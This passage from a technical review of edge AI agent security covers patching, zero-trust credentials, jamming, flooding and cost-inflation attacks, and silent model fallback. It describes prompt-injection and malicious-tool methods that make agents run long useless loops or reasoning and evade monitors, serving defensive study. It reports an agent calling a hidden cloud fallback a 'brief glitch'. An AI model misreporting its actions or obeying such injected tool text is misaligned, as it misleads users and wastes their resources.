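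The record became public on 8 May, and version 1.83.7 fixes the flaw. On 8 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Federal agencies had until 22 June to deal with it, according to CIRCL (2026), which republishes the catalogue. The entry confirms attacks but doesn't name victims or describe losses.

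The flaw shows a drawback of pinning. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it published a verified release. Version 1.82.6 and the clean version of 30 March were both free of the malicious code, but both contained the command flaw. An operator who pinned either version and did not update it was still open to attack in June.

Waiting to install updates also carries risk. Paganini (2026) reports in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* that attackers exploited an earlier LiteLLM flaw, which exposed the router's database, within days of the flaw's publication in April. PyPI therefore advises operators to let security fixes skip the waiting period.

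A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. A directive described by CISA (2026) specifies when federal agencies must check whether attackers got in before the patch. An edge operator would have to make the same check and replace any credentials an intruder could have copied.

### Why scattered machines are hard to patch and watch

DJI could repair its fault centrally because every vacuum used the company's servers, but with LiteLLM, each operator had to install the fix. Hou and colleagues similarly note that large platforms can patch many services efficiently, while security practices vary among the smaller hosts, where they found more than 100,000 services.

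In July 2026 guidance on AI at the network edge, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says that edge devices are often in public or uncontrolled places and may be offline when a patch is released. A failed update can also require a site visit, which costs far more for a cabinet beside a base station than for a server in a staffed data centre. If an operator with 1,000 edge servers updates 98% of them on the first day, 20 are still vulnerable. If all the servers share a credential, an attacker who steals it from one of those 20 could use it to access the rest.

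Edge devices are also hard to monitor. A disconnected server can't report an intrusion, so the Canadian Centre recommends that devices store signed logs until they reconnect and that they be able to isolate themselves. In homes, there may be no one to receive the warning. SentinelOne could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the Ollama hosts, depending on the method. It also notes that security teams often have no legal authority over a machine in someone's house.

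### Zero trust as a procedure

Many networks rely on a perimeter, such as a firewall or private network, and trust whatever is inside it. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of zero trust, warn that an attacker who compromises one component can then move on to others. Zero trust drops the assumption that a machine is safe because of where it is or because it passed an earlier check. For an edge server, the advice of the Canadian Centre and of Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) amounts to the following procedure:

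1. **Identify the node.** The operator gives each server its own identity and private key. If the servers shared one identity, the operator couldn't block a stolen server without blocking the rest.
2. **Check its state.** Before the server receives any secrets, it has to prove through attestation that it is running approved software. Microsoft also asks for evidence of where the model, tool descriptions and other files came from, because an approved machine can load a poisoned file.
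3. **Give it a narrow, short-lived credential.** The credential covers only the current task. Microsoft recommends tying it to the approved software as well, so that a thief can't simply copy it to another machine.
4. **Renew or revoke it.** Microsoft treats access as a lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. If someone steals the server, the operator cancels its identity and, if it connects again, erases it remotely.

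Microsoft adds that a model should only recommend actions. A separate program with fixed rules should approve each action and release the credential for it. Dangerous or irreversible actions should need independent approval.

These steps are recommended practice, but neither Microsoft nor the Canadian Centre reports a test of them on a fleet of edge servers. The incidents give some evidence for individual steps. Access rules for each topic would have blocked the wildcard subscription at DJI, and a check of the user's role would have stopped low-privilege users from exploiting the LiteLLM flaw. But the incidents don't show how well the whole procedure works, how much it costs to run, or how often it would lock out a healthy server.

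### A stolen server with two kinds of credential

Suppose the edge server in the courier example serves 200 homes, and a thief steals it at 14:56. The consequences depend on which credential the server holds.

| | Permanent master key | Ten-minute permission |
|---|---|---|
| Doors it opens | All 200 front doors | The courier customer's front door |
| When it works | At any time, until the operator replaces the key in every lock | From 14:55 to 15:05 |
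| If nobody notices the theft | It keeps working | It expires at 15:05 |
| Repair | Replace the key in 200 locks | Cancel one server's identity |

If the operator takes 24 hours to discover the theft and replace every key, the master key exposes 200 doors for 24 hours, or 4,800 door-hours. The short permission exposes one door for at most 10 minutes, or 1/6 of a door-hour, which is 28,800 times less. These numbers are invented, but they show that the reductions from limiting the number of doors and limiting the time multiply together.

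The calculation assumes that the thief can't obtain another permission. But until the operator cancels the server's identity, the thief might restart the server, pass the checks and request one. The service that issues permissions should therefore also require approval from the user's phone for each delivery. That service is also a valuable target, since whoever controls it can open any door it covers. Running it on each family's own hub would limit a compromise to one home.

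A short lifetime also helps when a lock is offline. Microsoft warns that disconnected systems can't rely on live revocation, so a lock may never receive notice that the operator has cancelled a server. If the lock has an accurate clock, it can still reject the permission after 15:05. The other data on the server needs separate protection. Encrypting the disk would keep the thief from reading the calendar entries, unless the key is stored in readable form on the same machine.

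Short-lived permissions make the agent depend on the service that issues them. A server that needed continuous access would have to renew a ten-minute permission 144 times a day. The courier agent needs only one permission, but the door stays shut if the issuing service is unreachable from 14:55 to 15:05.

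## Denial of service by jamming, flooding and costly tasks

An attacker who can't read or change the courier request may still be able to stop it. A few minutes of disruption around three o'clock could leave the courier outside. The attacker could jam a radio link, send the edge node more requests than it can handle, or send a few requests that need so much computation that the node can't process any others.

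### Jamming the radio link

Jamming means transmitting noise or false signals on the frequencies a device uses, so the receiver can't pick out the real signal. Encryption doesn't prevent it, because the attacker doesn't need to read the data being sent.

*Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks* (2026) imitated a jammer in a laboratory by adding noise to an emulated 5G link. As the noise grew, more blocks of data arrived damaged and the sender had to transmit them again. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, a block needs an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts, which is about 1.1 at a 10% failure rate and 10 at 90%. Real senders give up after a certain number of attempts, so heavy jamming causes losses as well as delays.

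A jammer can keep a phone off the network by disrupting only its requests to connect. A phone with no active connection first has to ask the base station for access on a shared channel. *Jamming Attacks on the Random Access Channel in 5G and B5G Networks* (2026) tested an attack on this step with a Samsung phone and a small experimental base station. The attacker's false access requests made the base station raise its noise threshold, so it no longer recognised the phone's genuine requests. An agent that sends short messages hours apart is probably more exposed to this attack than a long phone call is, because the phone has to reconnect for each message.

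There is less evidence from working networks. *On the Resilience of 5G NR Against Jamming* (2026) notes that jammers are illegal to buy or operate in many countries and uses a simulator instead.

In the courier example, the radio link between the hub and the lock is the most sensitive. If a jammer blocks the unlock command, the courier has to leave, and if it blocks the later lock command, the house stays unlocked. A lock that relocks itself after a minute avoids the second problem without needing a radio link.

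### Could jamming turn "do not" into "do"?

Xie and colleagues argue that jamming can change the meaning of a prompt, but they offer no experiment to support this. In their example, interference turns "do not" into "do", and the model then gives an unsafe response.

In standard text encoding, "not" and "now" differ by only two bits, so errors in those two bits would turn "do not open the door" into "do now open the door". Replacing "not" with three spaces would take errors in 12 specific bits.

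However, the altered text would normally have to pass two checks. The first is error detection, in which the sender calculates a short check value from each block of data and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the receiver discards the block and the sender tries again. 5G uses a 24-bit check value for larger blocks, which misses random damage in about one in 16.8 million damaged blocks.

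The second check is authenticated encryption in TLS, which detects altered text using a tag that depends on a secret key. The tag is usually 128 bits long, so random damage has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of passing the check. If the tag is wrong, TLS closes the connection without giving the text to the agent. The agent therefore receives either the original "do not" or nothing, and jamming causes only loss and delay.

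The claim could still hold for a service that encrypts its messages but leaves out the authentication tag, perhaps to save time. With many ciphers, changing one bit of the encrypted message changes the same bit of the decrypted text. Random noise would usually still fail the error check. An attacker who can send forged packets is a greater danger, because error detection uses no secret, so the attacker can calculate a valid check value.

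Live speech is a more realistic case. Voice services often skip lost packets because waiting for them would interrupt the conversation. If each packet holds 20 milliseconds of sound, the word "not" might fill ten packets, and a fifth of a second of jamming could remove it, yet every packet that arrived would be genuine. The courier request avoids this risk because the phone turns the speech into text before sending it.

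Jamming could also cut off a reply partway through. If the phone reads replies aloud as they arrive, the listener could hear only "Let the courier in" when the full reply was "Let the courier in, but not before three". For the same reason, an agent should wait for a complete tool call before running it.

### Flooding a small node

A flood can fill the node's internet link, use up the connections it can keep open, or tie up the model. A login check helps only with the last. It can reject a stranger's request before the model starts work, but it can't clear a link that is already full of unwanted packets.

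A simple queue shows why a node can slow down long before it reaches its limit. Suppose one machine handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random and independently, and the time needed for each varies randomly around an average (an exponential distribution). The queue can be any length, nobody leaves it, and the arrival rate stays constant for long enough to reach a stable average. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, give the average wait in such a queue. Adding the time needed to handle the request itself gives

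W = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

where W is the average time from arrival to completion, and both rates are in requests per second. For a node that can handle two requests a second, the results are:

| Arrivals per second | Average time to completion |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 second |
| 1.5 | 2 seconds |
| 1.9 | 10 seconds |
| 1.99 | 100 seconds |
| 2.0 or more | No stable average; the queue keeps growing |

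An attacker who adds one request every 2.5 seconds raises the average time per call from 2 seconds to 10. The courier task needs three model calls, so if each call joins this queue, the task's average total time rises from 6 seconds to 30.

Real model servers often process several requests together and refuse new ones when the queue is full, so these times are not predictions. A queue this close to its limit also takes minutes to build up, so a short burst would do less harm. But in most queues, delay still rises steeply as spare capacity runs out.

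A small node fails sooner because it has less spare capacity. At 1.5 requests a second, the example node can take another 0.5 a second. A data centre with 100 times the capacity and the same percentage load can take another 50 a second, so the attacker's 0.4 requests a second would use less than 1% of that spare capacity.

### When several nodes help

Suppose two of these nodes each receive 1.5 requests a second, and the attacker sends another 0.4 a second to one of them. If the nodes work separately, the average time on that node is 10 seconds. If they share one queue and either can take the next request, the average for everyone rises from 1.1 seconds before the attack to about 1.8 seconds.

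This assumes that moving a request takes no time and that both nodes can do the work. But the second node may need the user's calendar and the credential for the lock, which would put those secrets on another machine. Sharing also lets a larger flood slow down both nodes.

Extra nodes don't help when the bottleneck is something they share, such as a radio link, the home hub or a cloud model. *GateDrain* demonstrates an attack on a shared cloud model. In the system it studies, a small image model at the edge answers when it is confident and sends uncertain cases to a larger model in the cloud. An attacker can slightly alter images to make the small model less confident, so more of them go to the cloud even though the system receives the same number of requests. In the main test, this raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

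The simulated system received 50 images a second, and its cloud model could handle about 36.5. Normally it sent about 23 a second to the cloud. If half of all the images came from the attacker, the cloud model would reach its limit:

50 × (0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 1) = 36.5

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that the time within which 99% of ordinary users' cloud requests finished rose by a factor of 10.46 in the main simulation, and by factors of 2.26 to 12.8 under four arrival patterns. The study used image models, not agents. An edge agent that sends difficult prompts to a larger model could have the same weakness, but an attacker would need a different way to make prompts look difficult.

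### Longer answers and longer tasks

An attacker can send a request that takes a lot of computation but is normal in size and arrives at a normal rate, so a filter that counts requests or bytes may not detect it. Some of these requests make the model write a longer answer, and others make the agent perform more steps or process more stored text.

The survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues describes one method of the first kind, Engorgio, which makes models write answers 2 to 13 times longer than normal by making them less likely to stop. If the operator limits each answer to M tokens, the attack can't make a single answer longer than that. But an agent that goes through n rounds can produce up to n × M tokens, so attacks on the agent's loop can do much more damage.

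*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes such an attack. The attacker runs a tool that the agent has a normal reason to use. Before returning the correct result, the tool requests several more calls, each with a long, useless input that the model has to write.

One study tested six models on 464 tasks, using a simulated agent. With Llama 3.3 70B on one set of tasks, the average output rose from 260 tokens to 81,830. The largest increase was 658-fold, for a model that normally needed 87 tokens. Energy use rose roughly 100- to 560-fold, and other work on the same server ran at about half its normal speed.

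In 76.3% to 96.2% of cases, depending on the model and task set, the attack caused the long chain of calls and the agent still reached the right answer. Monitors that looked for suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because each step looked like part of the job.

A real agent may limit the damage in ways that the simulated one couldn't. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, put a similar attack into a malicious skill for OpenClaw, the open-source agent, and tested it with three commercial models. The attack used 2.74 to 16.40 times as many input tokens as a normal request and 2.12 to 15.55 times as many output tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept its input below three times the normal amount by writing a short program to produce the useless text. At the most demanding setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $1.01 to run instead of $0.19 and still didn't return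 the expected result.

The lower figure of six to seven times that some later work cites probably comes from the preliminary version of *Clawdrain*, from March. *Clawdrain* uses different models and tasks from *Beyond Max Tokens*, so comparing their results doesn't directly measure the benefit of a real agent. The comparison does show that the factor of 658 is a poor guide to what an OpenClaw user would face.

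### Wasting the model's reasoning

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A short hidden instruction leads the agent to a web page the attacker controls. The page contains a difficult reasoning problem and text that encourages the model to keep reasoning at length in later steps. The agent stores this text with the rest of the conversation, so one visit can slow down the whole task. The attack is a prompt injection, so a model that ignored the hidden instruction would avoid the delay.

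The researchers tested shopping, email and computer-control agents. Under attack, the shopping agent running Llama 3.1 70B took an average of 325 seconds instead of 30 and produced 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens. Its accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 95% without the attack. For a courier waiting on a reply, a delay of about five minutes could matter more than a wrong word.

Getting the agent to visit the page was harder. Attackers succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases when they had full access to the model's internals, and in 39% to 58% when they had only ordinary access to commercial models. Those commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are now several generations old, so the success rates may not apply to current agents.

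### Paying repeatedly for the same text

Denial of wallet means running up a bill that the victim has to pay. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who controls the results of a tool that the user has already approved. The agent resends the conversation with every model call, so the user pays for each result repeatedly.

If the first prompt has P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens, and the agent makes N model calls, the total input is

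N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

With P and T both equal to 1,000, 10 calls use 55,000 input tokens and 20 calls use 210,000, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the input tokens used. Benign tools cause the same growth, but an attacker can return longer results and invent reasons for the agent to make more calls.

In one small test, the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to only the first result. The next three model calls each contained 404 to 407 extra tokens, which confirms that the agent kept resending the padding.

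The main experiment had 243 runs across six model families. In the most extreme run, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first model call. This ratio isn't comparable with the 658 in *Beyond Max Tokens*, because it compares a whole session with its own first call and would be above 1 for any long session.

The median cost of the 69 attack sessions with a known price was $0.715, and the highest was $3.404. The most expensive of nine normal sessions cost $0.025, but those sessions involved a different task. With the number of rounds fixed at four, the simplest attack raised the cost by only 25% to 31%, so most of the extra cost seems to come from keeping the agent working longer.

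### What researchers have tested on edge hardware

None of these four studies ran its language models on edge hardware. *Beyond Max Tokens* used eight H200 data-centre processors, and *OTora* used similar processors and commercial services. The other two used commercial models in the cloud, although the OpenClaw agent itself ran locally.

The results from edge hardware mostly involve other kinds of AI. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes an attack that made the AI accelerators on two Snapdragon phone chips do more work, increasing battery consumption by 14% to 21% without reducing accuracy. The survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues cites an attack on machine translation that used more than 30 times the normal battery power on a mobile device. It also cites an attack that slowed an object detector on a Jetson, a small computer for robots and cameras, to 13 frames a second. A defence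 raised the speed to 43.

These tests show that inputs that require heavy computation can affect small devices, but they don't show how much an attack would slow down an edge agent. As a rough estimate from the token counts, a node that produces 20 tokens a second would need 13 seconds for 260 tokens and about 68 minutes for 81,830. If the node handled one task at a time, a single attack starting at two o'clock could delay the courier's request until after three.

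An owner who runs the model on the node itself doesn't pay per token, so they would notice the attack as delay, heat and electricity use. If the owner pays a cloud provider for the model, the same attack also costs money.

### Limits on tokens, tool calls, time and money

The most direct defence is to stop a task once it has used a fixed amount of a resource. The agent's software has to enforce the limit, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to be brief.

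| Limit | What it controls | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The length of each answer or of the whole task | Cuts off long but legitimate work |
| Tool calls | Repeated loops | May stop a task just before its last step |
| Time | How long one task can occupy the node | Honest tasks may also fail when the node is busy |
| Money | The bill for a task or a day | An attacker can use up the allowance and stop the agent |

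In *Beyond Max Tokens*, limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the cost of each attack but rarely stopped it. The attack used as much of the allowance as it could, and the task was often still completed. With a limit of $0.10 per task, an attacker who interferes with 1,000 tasks can still waste up to about $100. A daily limit reduces that loss, but legitimate tasks also stop once the money runs out.

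Zhang, Xia and colleagues combined limits on total input, growth in input, tool calls and spending. Together, the limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of three levels of strictness. The attacks were replayed, so the attacker could not adapt to the limits.

The middle setting also stopped all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps, because it allowed only five consecutive rounds of tool calls. When the researchers allowed more rounds as long as the stored text grew slowly, the tool-call limit stopped none of these tasks, and the system still stopped all the recorded attacks. The money limit still interrupted seven of the legitimate tasks.

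In a separate test of 24 tasks, 13 finished under a fixed limit of $0.10, and nine others reached the limit with one of their ten stages left. Under a schedule that released up to $0.16 after the software confirmed progress, 22 finished. The researchers warn that the larger budget, rather than the progress checks, may explain the improvement.

The courier task needs only two tool calls, so a strict limit would rarely interrupt it. A home agent can use tighter limits than a research or coding agent, but its developer has to consider what happens when a task stops halfway. If the agent reaches its limit after unlocking a door, something else has to lock it again.

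Agents can also store less text. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested replacing old tool results with short summaries produced by ordinary software. With these summaries, agents succeeded on tasks that required earlier results in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with another. Deleting the old results instead reduced this to 2 of 12 for both. In a separate set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21% to 36% more than summarising or deleting them.

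Such controls appear uncommon. The researchers found at least one of these types of limit in 17 of 95 randomly sampled public code projects for MCP tool servers and connections, and only one project limited costs. The audit could not detect limits that operators set outside the code. The makers of one MCP software kit replied that the agent's software should be responsible for such limits.

### Separate queues and admission control

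Limits on each task don't stop many small requests from filling the queue. One solution is to reserve part of the node for urgent work. Suppose the 1.5 requests a second in the earlier example include 0.05 door commands a second, and the operator reserves a quarter of the node's capacity for them. By the same formula, a door command takes about 2.2 seconds on average, however long the other queue becomes. But the rest of the node can handle only 1.5 requests a second, and 1.45 arrive, so the average time for these other requests rises from 2 seconds to 20 even without an attack.

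A priority queue wastes less capacity. The node finishes the request it is working on, then takes any waiting door command before other requests. Under the same assumptions, a door command takes about 0.9 seconds on average, and other requests still take about 2 seconds. If an attacker floods the ordinary queue, a door command takes about 1 second. This protection fails if the attacker can mark their requests as urgent. It also needs a time limit on each request, because a door command could otherwise wait 68 minutes behind one costly task.

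Admission control decides which requests may join the queue at all. *GateDrain* tested a common method that gives each user an allowance of B requests, refilled at a rate of R per second. In t seconds, a user can submit at most

B + R × t

An attacker with 100 accounts gets 100 allowances, so the system can also set one shared allowance for everyone who hasn't logged in. In a simulated attack with many accounts, 99% of ordinary users' requests finished within 85 milliseconds with the shared allowance, compared with about 1.7 seconds without it.

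The drawback was worse service for honest users without a login. The system rejected 52.1% of their requests to the cloud model, up from 2.8%, and returned the small edge model's answer instead. This reduced overall accuracy from 89.7% to 85.5% when no attackers were present. An agent might have no safe fallback answer to return, and sending the rejected requests to another cloud model would expose the user's data to another party.

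### Spare radio paths

These queues don't help if the request can't reach the node. A second path, such as a mobile connection alongside home Wi-Fi, can keep the service running when the first fails. If each path is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are unavailable at the same time 0.01% of the time. Jamming can make both fail together, because one attacker near the house may be able to block both frequencies. A cable is a better backup against jamming where the device can use one.

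Spare paths cost money, use battery power and give another network operator information about the traffic. Xie and colleagues list stronger transmission as another defence against jamming, but it uses more energy and makes the signal easier to intercept. Covert communication relies on signals weak enough to hide, which also makes them easy to drown out.

For a planned event, the agent can avoid some of the risk by acting early. If it sends the approved opening time to the hub at noon, the hub can open the door at 15:00 without contacting the edge node, the model or the user's phone. A flood or a jammed mobile link at 15:00 would not stop the door from opening, although a jammer near the house could still block a wireless connection between the hub and the lock. But if the user cancels the delivery at 14:55, the same flood or jammer could stop the cancellation from reaching the hub, and the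 door would open anyway.

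## What happens when an edge agent switches to a backup

When jamming, flooding or an ordinary fault stops part of an agent service, the software may switch to a backup automatically. Fallback means switching to another model or provider, which changes who can read the prompt. Failover means switching to another network path, for example from Wi-Fi to a mobile network. The prompt stays encrypted on the new path, but the agent may not be able to receive commands or send its records during the switch.

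### A fallback that the user didn't see

Zhan and colleagues forced a fallback in the smart home they studied by sending the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of sensor readings, more than its local model could take in. The model returned an error, and OpenClaw, the software running the agent, sent the request to Anthropic's cloud service instead. The user received no notification. The pattern of MQTT messages didn't change, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch".

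The researchers discovered the switch by recording the phone's network traffic from another machine. The phone had never looked up the address of Anthropic's service before the fallback, but did so ten times during it. Packets to and from the phone also rose from 190 to 434. These counts don't show how much of the sensor data reached Anthropic.

It is also unclear which model the phone switched from. The paper refers to the phone's "local model", but lists its agent as using Gemini 3.1 Pro, which runs in Google's cloud. If that list is right, the prompts were already leaving the home before the switch, and the test shows a change from one outside company to another. The user would still not have known which company had the data.

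An attacker could force such a switch by overloading the local model. A calendar invitation with a very long description might be enough, even if it contained no hidden instruction. The attack would be most useful to someone who controls a relay in the backup route, because they could then read the prompt and alter the tool call.

### What "no external data" covers

Zhan and colleagues found that no data left the private network, but this finding covers only device traffic (50 messages, 200 sensor readings and 30 light commands). According to the paper, the agents' prompts still went to cloud models. The ten cloud calls that sent 64,981 bytes involved a different workload, so the researchers also compared similar operations. A local operation used about 805 bytes, all inside the private network, while a cloud operation sent about 3,244 bytes outside it.

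If the phone sent all 109 kilobytes of sensor readings to Anthropic, that single fallback sent more data than the ten cloud calls combined.

### What OpenClaw does now

OpenClaw's current documentation, *Model failover*, describes different behaviour. The software now posts a notice that names the backup model and the reason for the switch, and it records the switch in its logs. But it doesn't post the notice in group chats or read it aloud, so a family that talks to its agent through a speaker could miss it. The software also reports the switch instead of asking permission.

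An input that is too long should no longer cause a fallback, because OpenClaw tries to shorten the stored conversation instead. A timeout can still trigger one, and OpenClaw treats error 499, the code in the forced-fallback test, as a timeout unless the error contains more specific information.

An owner can turn off fallback for a whole agent or for one scheduled job by setting an empty list of backup models. The courier task could therefore have a stricter rule than a request for a recipe. OpenClaw also doesn't substitute another model when the user has explicitly chosen one for the session.

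The default advice favours availability over privacy. OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends keeping cloud models as backups, although it describes a local-only setup as the strongest option for privacy. It also points to a tool that deliberately sends oversized prompts to the cloud.

### Error reports and half-finished tasks

A failure can expose data even if the agent never switches models. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) tested a design in which a cloud model writes a program and a small local model interprets the user's data. Normally, only the user's request leaves the device. If the program fails, the device also sends the cloud model an error report, which may contain some of the user's data. A failed attempt to read the calendar could therefore send the courier's entry to the cloud. The paper suggests letting the local model try to repair the program first.

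Switching models mid-task can also cause the agent to repeat an action. Suppose the first model's tool call unlocks the door, but the model fails before processing the result. If the backup model can't tell whether the command succeeded, it may resend the command after the user has locked the door. OpenClaw keeps the earlier conversation and instructs the agent to inspect interrupted actions before repeating them, but a model can fail to follow instructions. A safer design gives each approved unlock its own number and reuses that number for any retry, so the hub can reject the repeated command.

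### Half a minute without a record

In Zhan and colleagues' tests, a command took an average of 117 milliseconds to produce a confirmed change while the network was up, and 152 milliseconds or less in 95% of trials. After the researchers turned off the phone's Wi-Fi, the phone took 35.7 seconds to get through again on its backup path.

Restoring the network connection and the private encrypted tunnel took 33.6 seconds, almost all of that time. When the researchers blocked only the message broker and then unblocked it, the phone reconnected in an average of 9.3 milliseconds over 50 trials. Faster messaging software would therefore barely shorten the delay.

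The backup path used a USB cable and a tool that Android developers use for testing. Most phones would instead switch to a mobile network. Zhan and colleagues expect that switch to be faster and call 35.7 seconds a conservative upper bound. But they didn't test a mobile connection, and one with poor coverage could take longer.

The table applies these measurements to two cases involving a hypothetical door lock that takes 500 milliseconds to turn. In the offline case, the phone loses Wi-Fi just as its agent sends the command directly to the lock over Bluetooth.

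| Time after the command | Network up, command sent through the broker | Wi-Fi down, command sent over Bluetooth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent sends the command | The lock starts to turn |
| 36 ms | The broker has a copy that a monitor can read | Only the phone and the lock have a record |
| 93 ms | The lock starts to turn | The lock is still turning |
| 500 ms | The lock is still turning | The door is unlocked |
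| 593 ms | The door is unlocked | The door is unlocked |
| 35.7 seconds | The record has long been complete | The phone can send its record to the hub |

A monitor would have to act on the broker's copy of the command, because the hub can't confirm that the door is open until the lock has finished turning, which is too late. The monitor's command to lock the door would take about 93 milliseconds to arrive, which leaves at most 464 milliseconds to decide. In the offline case, the hub would register the opening about 35 seconds too late.

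This gap in the record can occur only if the agent has another way to reach the device. In the home that Zhan and colleagues tested, device commands went through the broker, so a disconnected phone couldn't have sent one. A command sent just before the connection failed would already be on the broker, although the phone's log of it could arrive late.

### Provider outages in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025, every request to Cloudflare's edge AI service failed for 2 hours and 28 minutes. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, explain that the service runs in many cities but depended on a central data store, part of which another cloud company hosted. Up to 97% of requests to Cloudflare's AI gateway also failed. A customer who relied on the gateway to switch providers would have lost both the model and the means of switching to a backup.

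The same outage affected records and security checks. Cloudflare's access system rejected all logins that depended on a user's identity, which kept intruders out but also locked out legitimate users. Some administrators' open sessions failed to save their command logs. Cloudflare also turned off part of its check for automated visitors to avoid blocking real people, and while that part was off, someone could reuse a valid token. The company says no attack caused the outage and it lost no data.

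In homes, devices usually just didn't respond. The Amazon cloud outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted about 14.5 hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. During the outage, users couldn't ask Alexa to turn off their lights (Engadget's *Amazon's AWS outage on October 20 knocked services like Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite*), and some reported that their Ring doorbells had stopped working (OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025)).

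Google Home speakers did not respond to voice commands for up to about 12 hours in August 2026. *Google Home devices should now be up and running again* (Schenck, 2026) reports that the devices gave no error message but could still be controlled manually through the phone app. A lock with a similar manual control could let the user open the door for the courier without a language model.

Backup providers can also fail at the same time. On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all had problems. By the times given in Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, all three incidents were in progress between 10:43 a.m. and 12:16 p.m. Eastern Time, although OpenAI had applied a first fix by 11:17. An agent with all three on its fallback list might have sent the user's prompt to each company in turn and still received no answer.

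Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports a separate explanation for each outage: an infrastructure fault at Anthropic, a routing error at OpenAI and an outage at the Memphis computing centre of SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Tauschek suggests that automatic switching may have put extra load on the remaining services, but has no direct evidence. Neither source reports how many agents switched providers or what data they sent.

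An agent service can also fail on its own. In November 2026, users couldn't start new runs of OpenAI's Workspace Agents for 9 hours and 42 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026).

### Keeping private data out of the fallback

One option is to mark certain data as private and have the agent's software refuse to send it to a cloud model. The mark has to cover anything derived from the data, such as a summary of a calendar entry. It also has to cover the whole conversation, because the agent resends earlier text with each model call. A firewall on the edge node can also block outside model providers in case the agent is misconfigured.

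If the local model then fails, the task fails too, and the courier stays outside. Even when the local model works, it may do the task less well than a cloud model. *Empowering Edge Agents* (2026) found that combining edge and cloud models balanced performance, resource use and privacy better than using either alone. A developer who keeps the courier request off the cloud can make a failure or poor result less likely by giving the local model only that day's deliveries instead of the full calendar.

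The order of the backups also affects where data goes during an outage. *SWARM-LLM* (2026) proposes a system that switches from the cloud to nearby machines, and then to the local device, when a connection fails. A gateway checks the privacy rules before any data leaves the site. This order keeps data closer to the user during an outage, but the user has to accept a weaker model then and cloud processing at other times.

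### Telling the user

The agent could ask the user before it sends private data to a new provider. The question should name the provider and the data, since "Use backup?" doesn't tell the user enough to decide. But a user who is in a meeting may not answer in time, for example before a courier leaves. Asking when the user first makes the request avoids this delay, although the user then has to decide about a failure that may never happen. If the agent asks often, people may also start approving its requests without reading them.

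Notifying the user after the switch doesn't delay the courier. It can't undo the data transfer, but it lets the user change the setting or ask the provider to delete the data.

### Keeping a record offline

A signed log on the device can fill the gap in the record once the connection returns. The agent's software adds an entry before each action and another when it knows the result. Each entry eᵢ includes a hash of the previous one:

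eᵢ = (i, time, action, H(eᵢ₋₁)), Sign(k, eᵢ's contents)

Here i is the entry's number, H is the hash function and k is the device's private key. If someone without the key changes or removes an entry in the middle, the hashes no longer match. They could still delete the latest entries without breaking the chain. The hub could detect this if the lock kept its own count of openings. If the lock had counted five openings and the log showed four, one entry would be missing.

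At 500 bytes per entry, a log of 1,000 entries takes up only half a megabyte. The log contains private information about when people come and go, so the device should encrypt it. Someone who controls the device and its key can write a false log, and even an accurate log can't stop an unauthorised opening.

### Waiting for a stable connection

Zhan and colleagues suggest postponing safety-critical actions when the network may be unstable, but they didn't test this or any other defence. In the courier example, the agent's software could keep the door locked unless the hub had answered a test message within the past two seconds. This would prevent the unrecorded door opening shown in the table, as long as the connection didn't fail immediately after the test.

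If the courier can wait a few minutes, a 35.7-second delay is only an annoyance, but an outage of 2 hours and 28 minutes would mean a missed delivery. An attacker who can disrupt the connection could also use the rule to keep the door shut. If the rule blocked only unlocking, the agent could still lock the door while offline, but people inside must always be able to open it by hand.

Sending the approved opening time to the hub in advance avoids the wait, and the hub can keep the log itself. But a late cancellation might not reach the hub, so the user has to choose beforehand between leaving a courier outside and having a door that may open after the delivery is cancelled.
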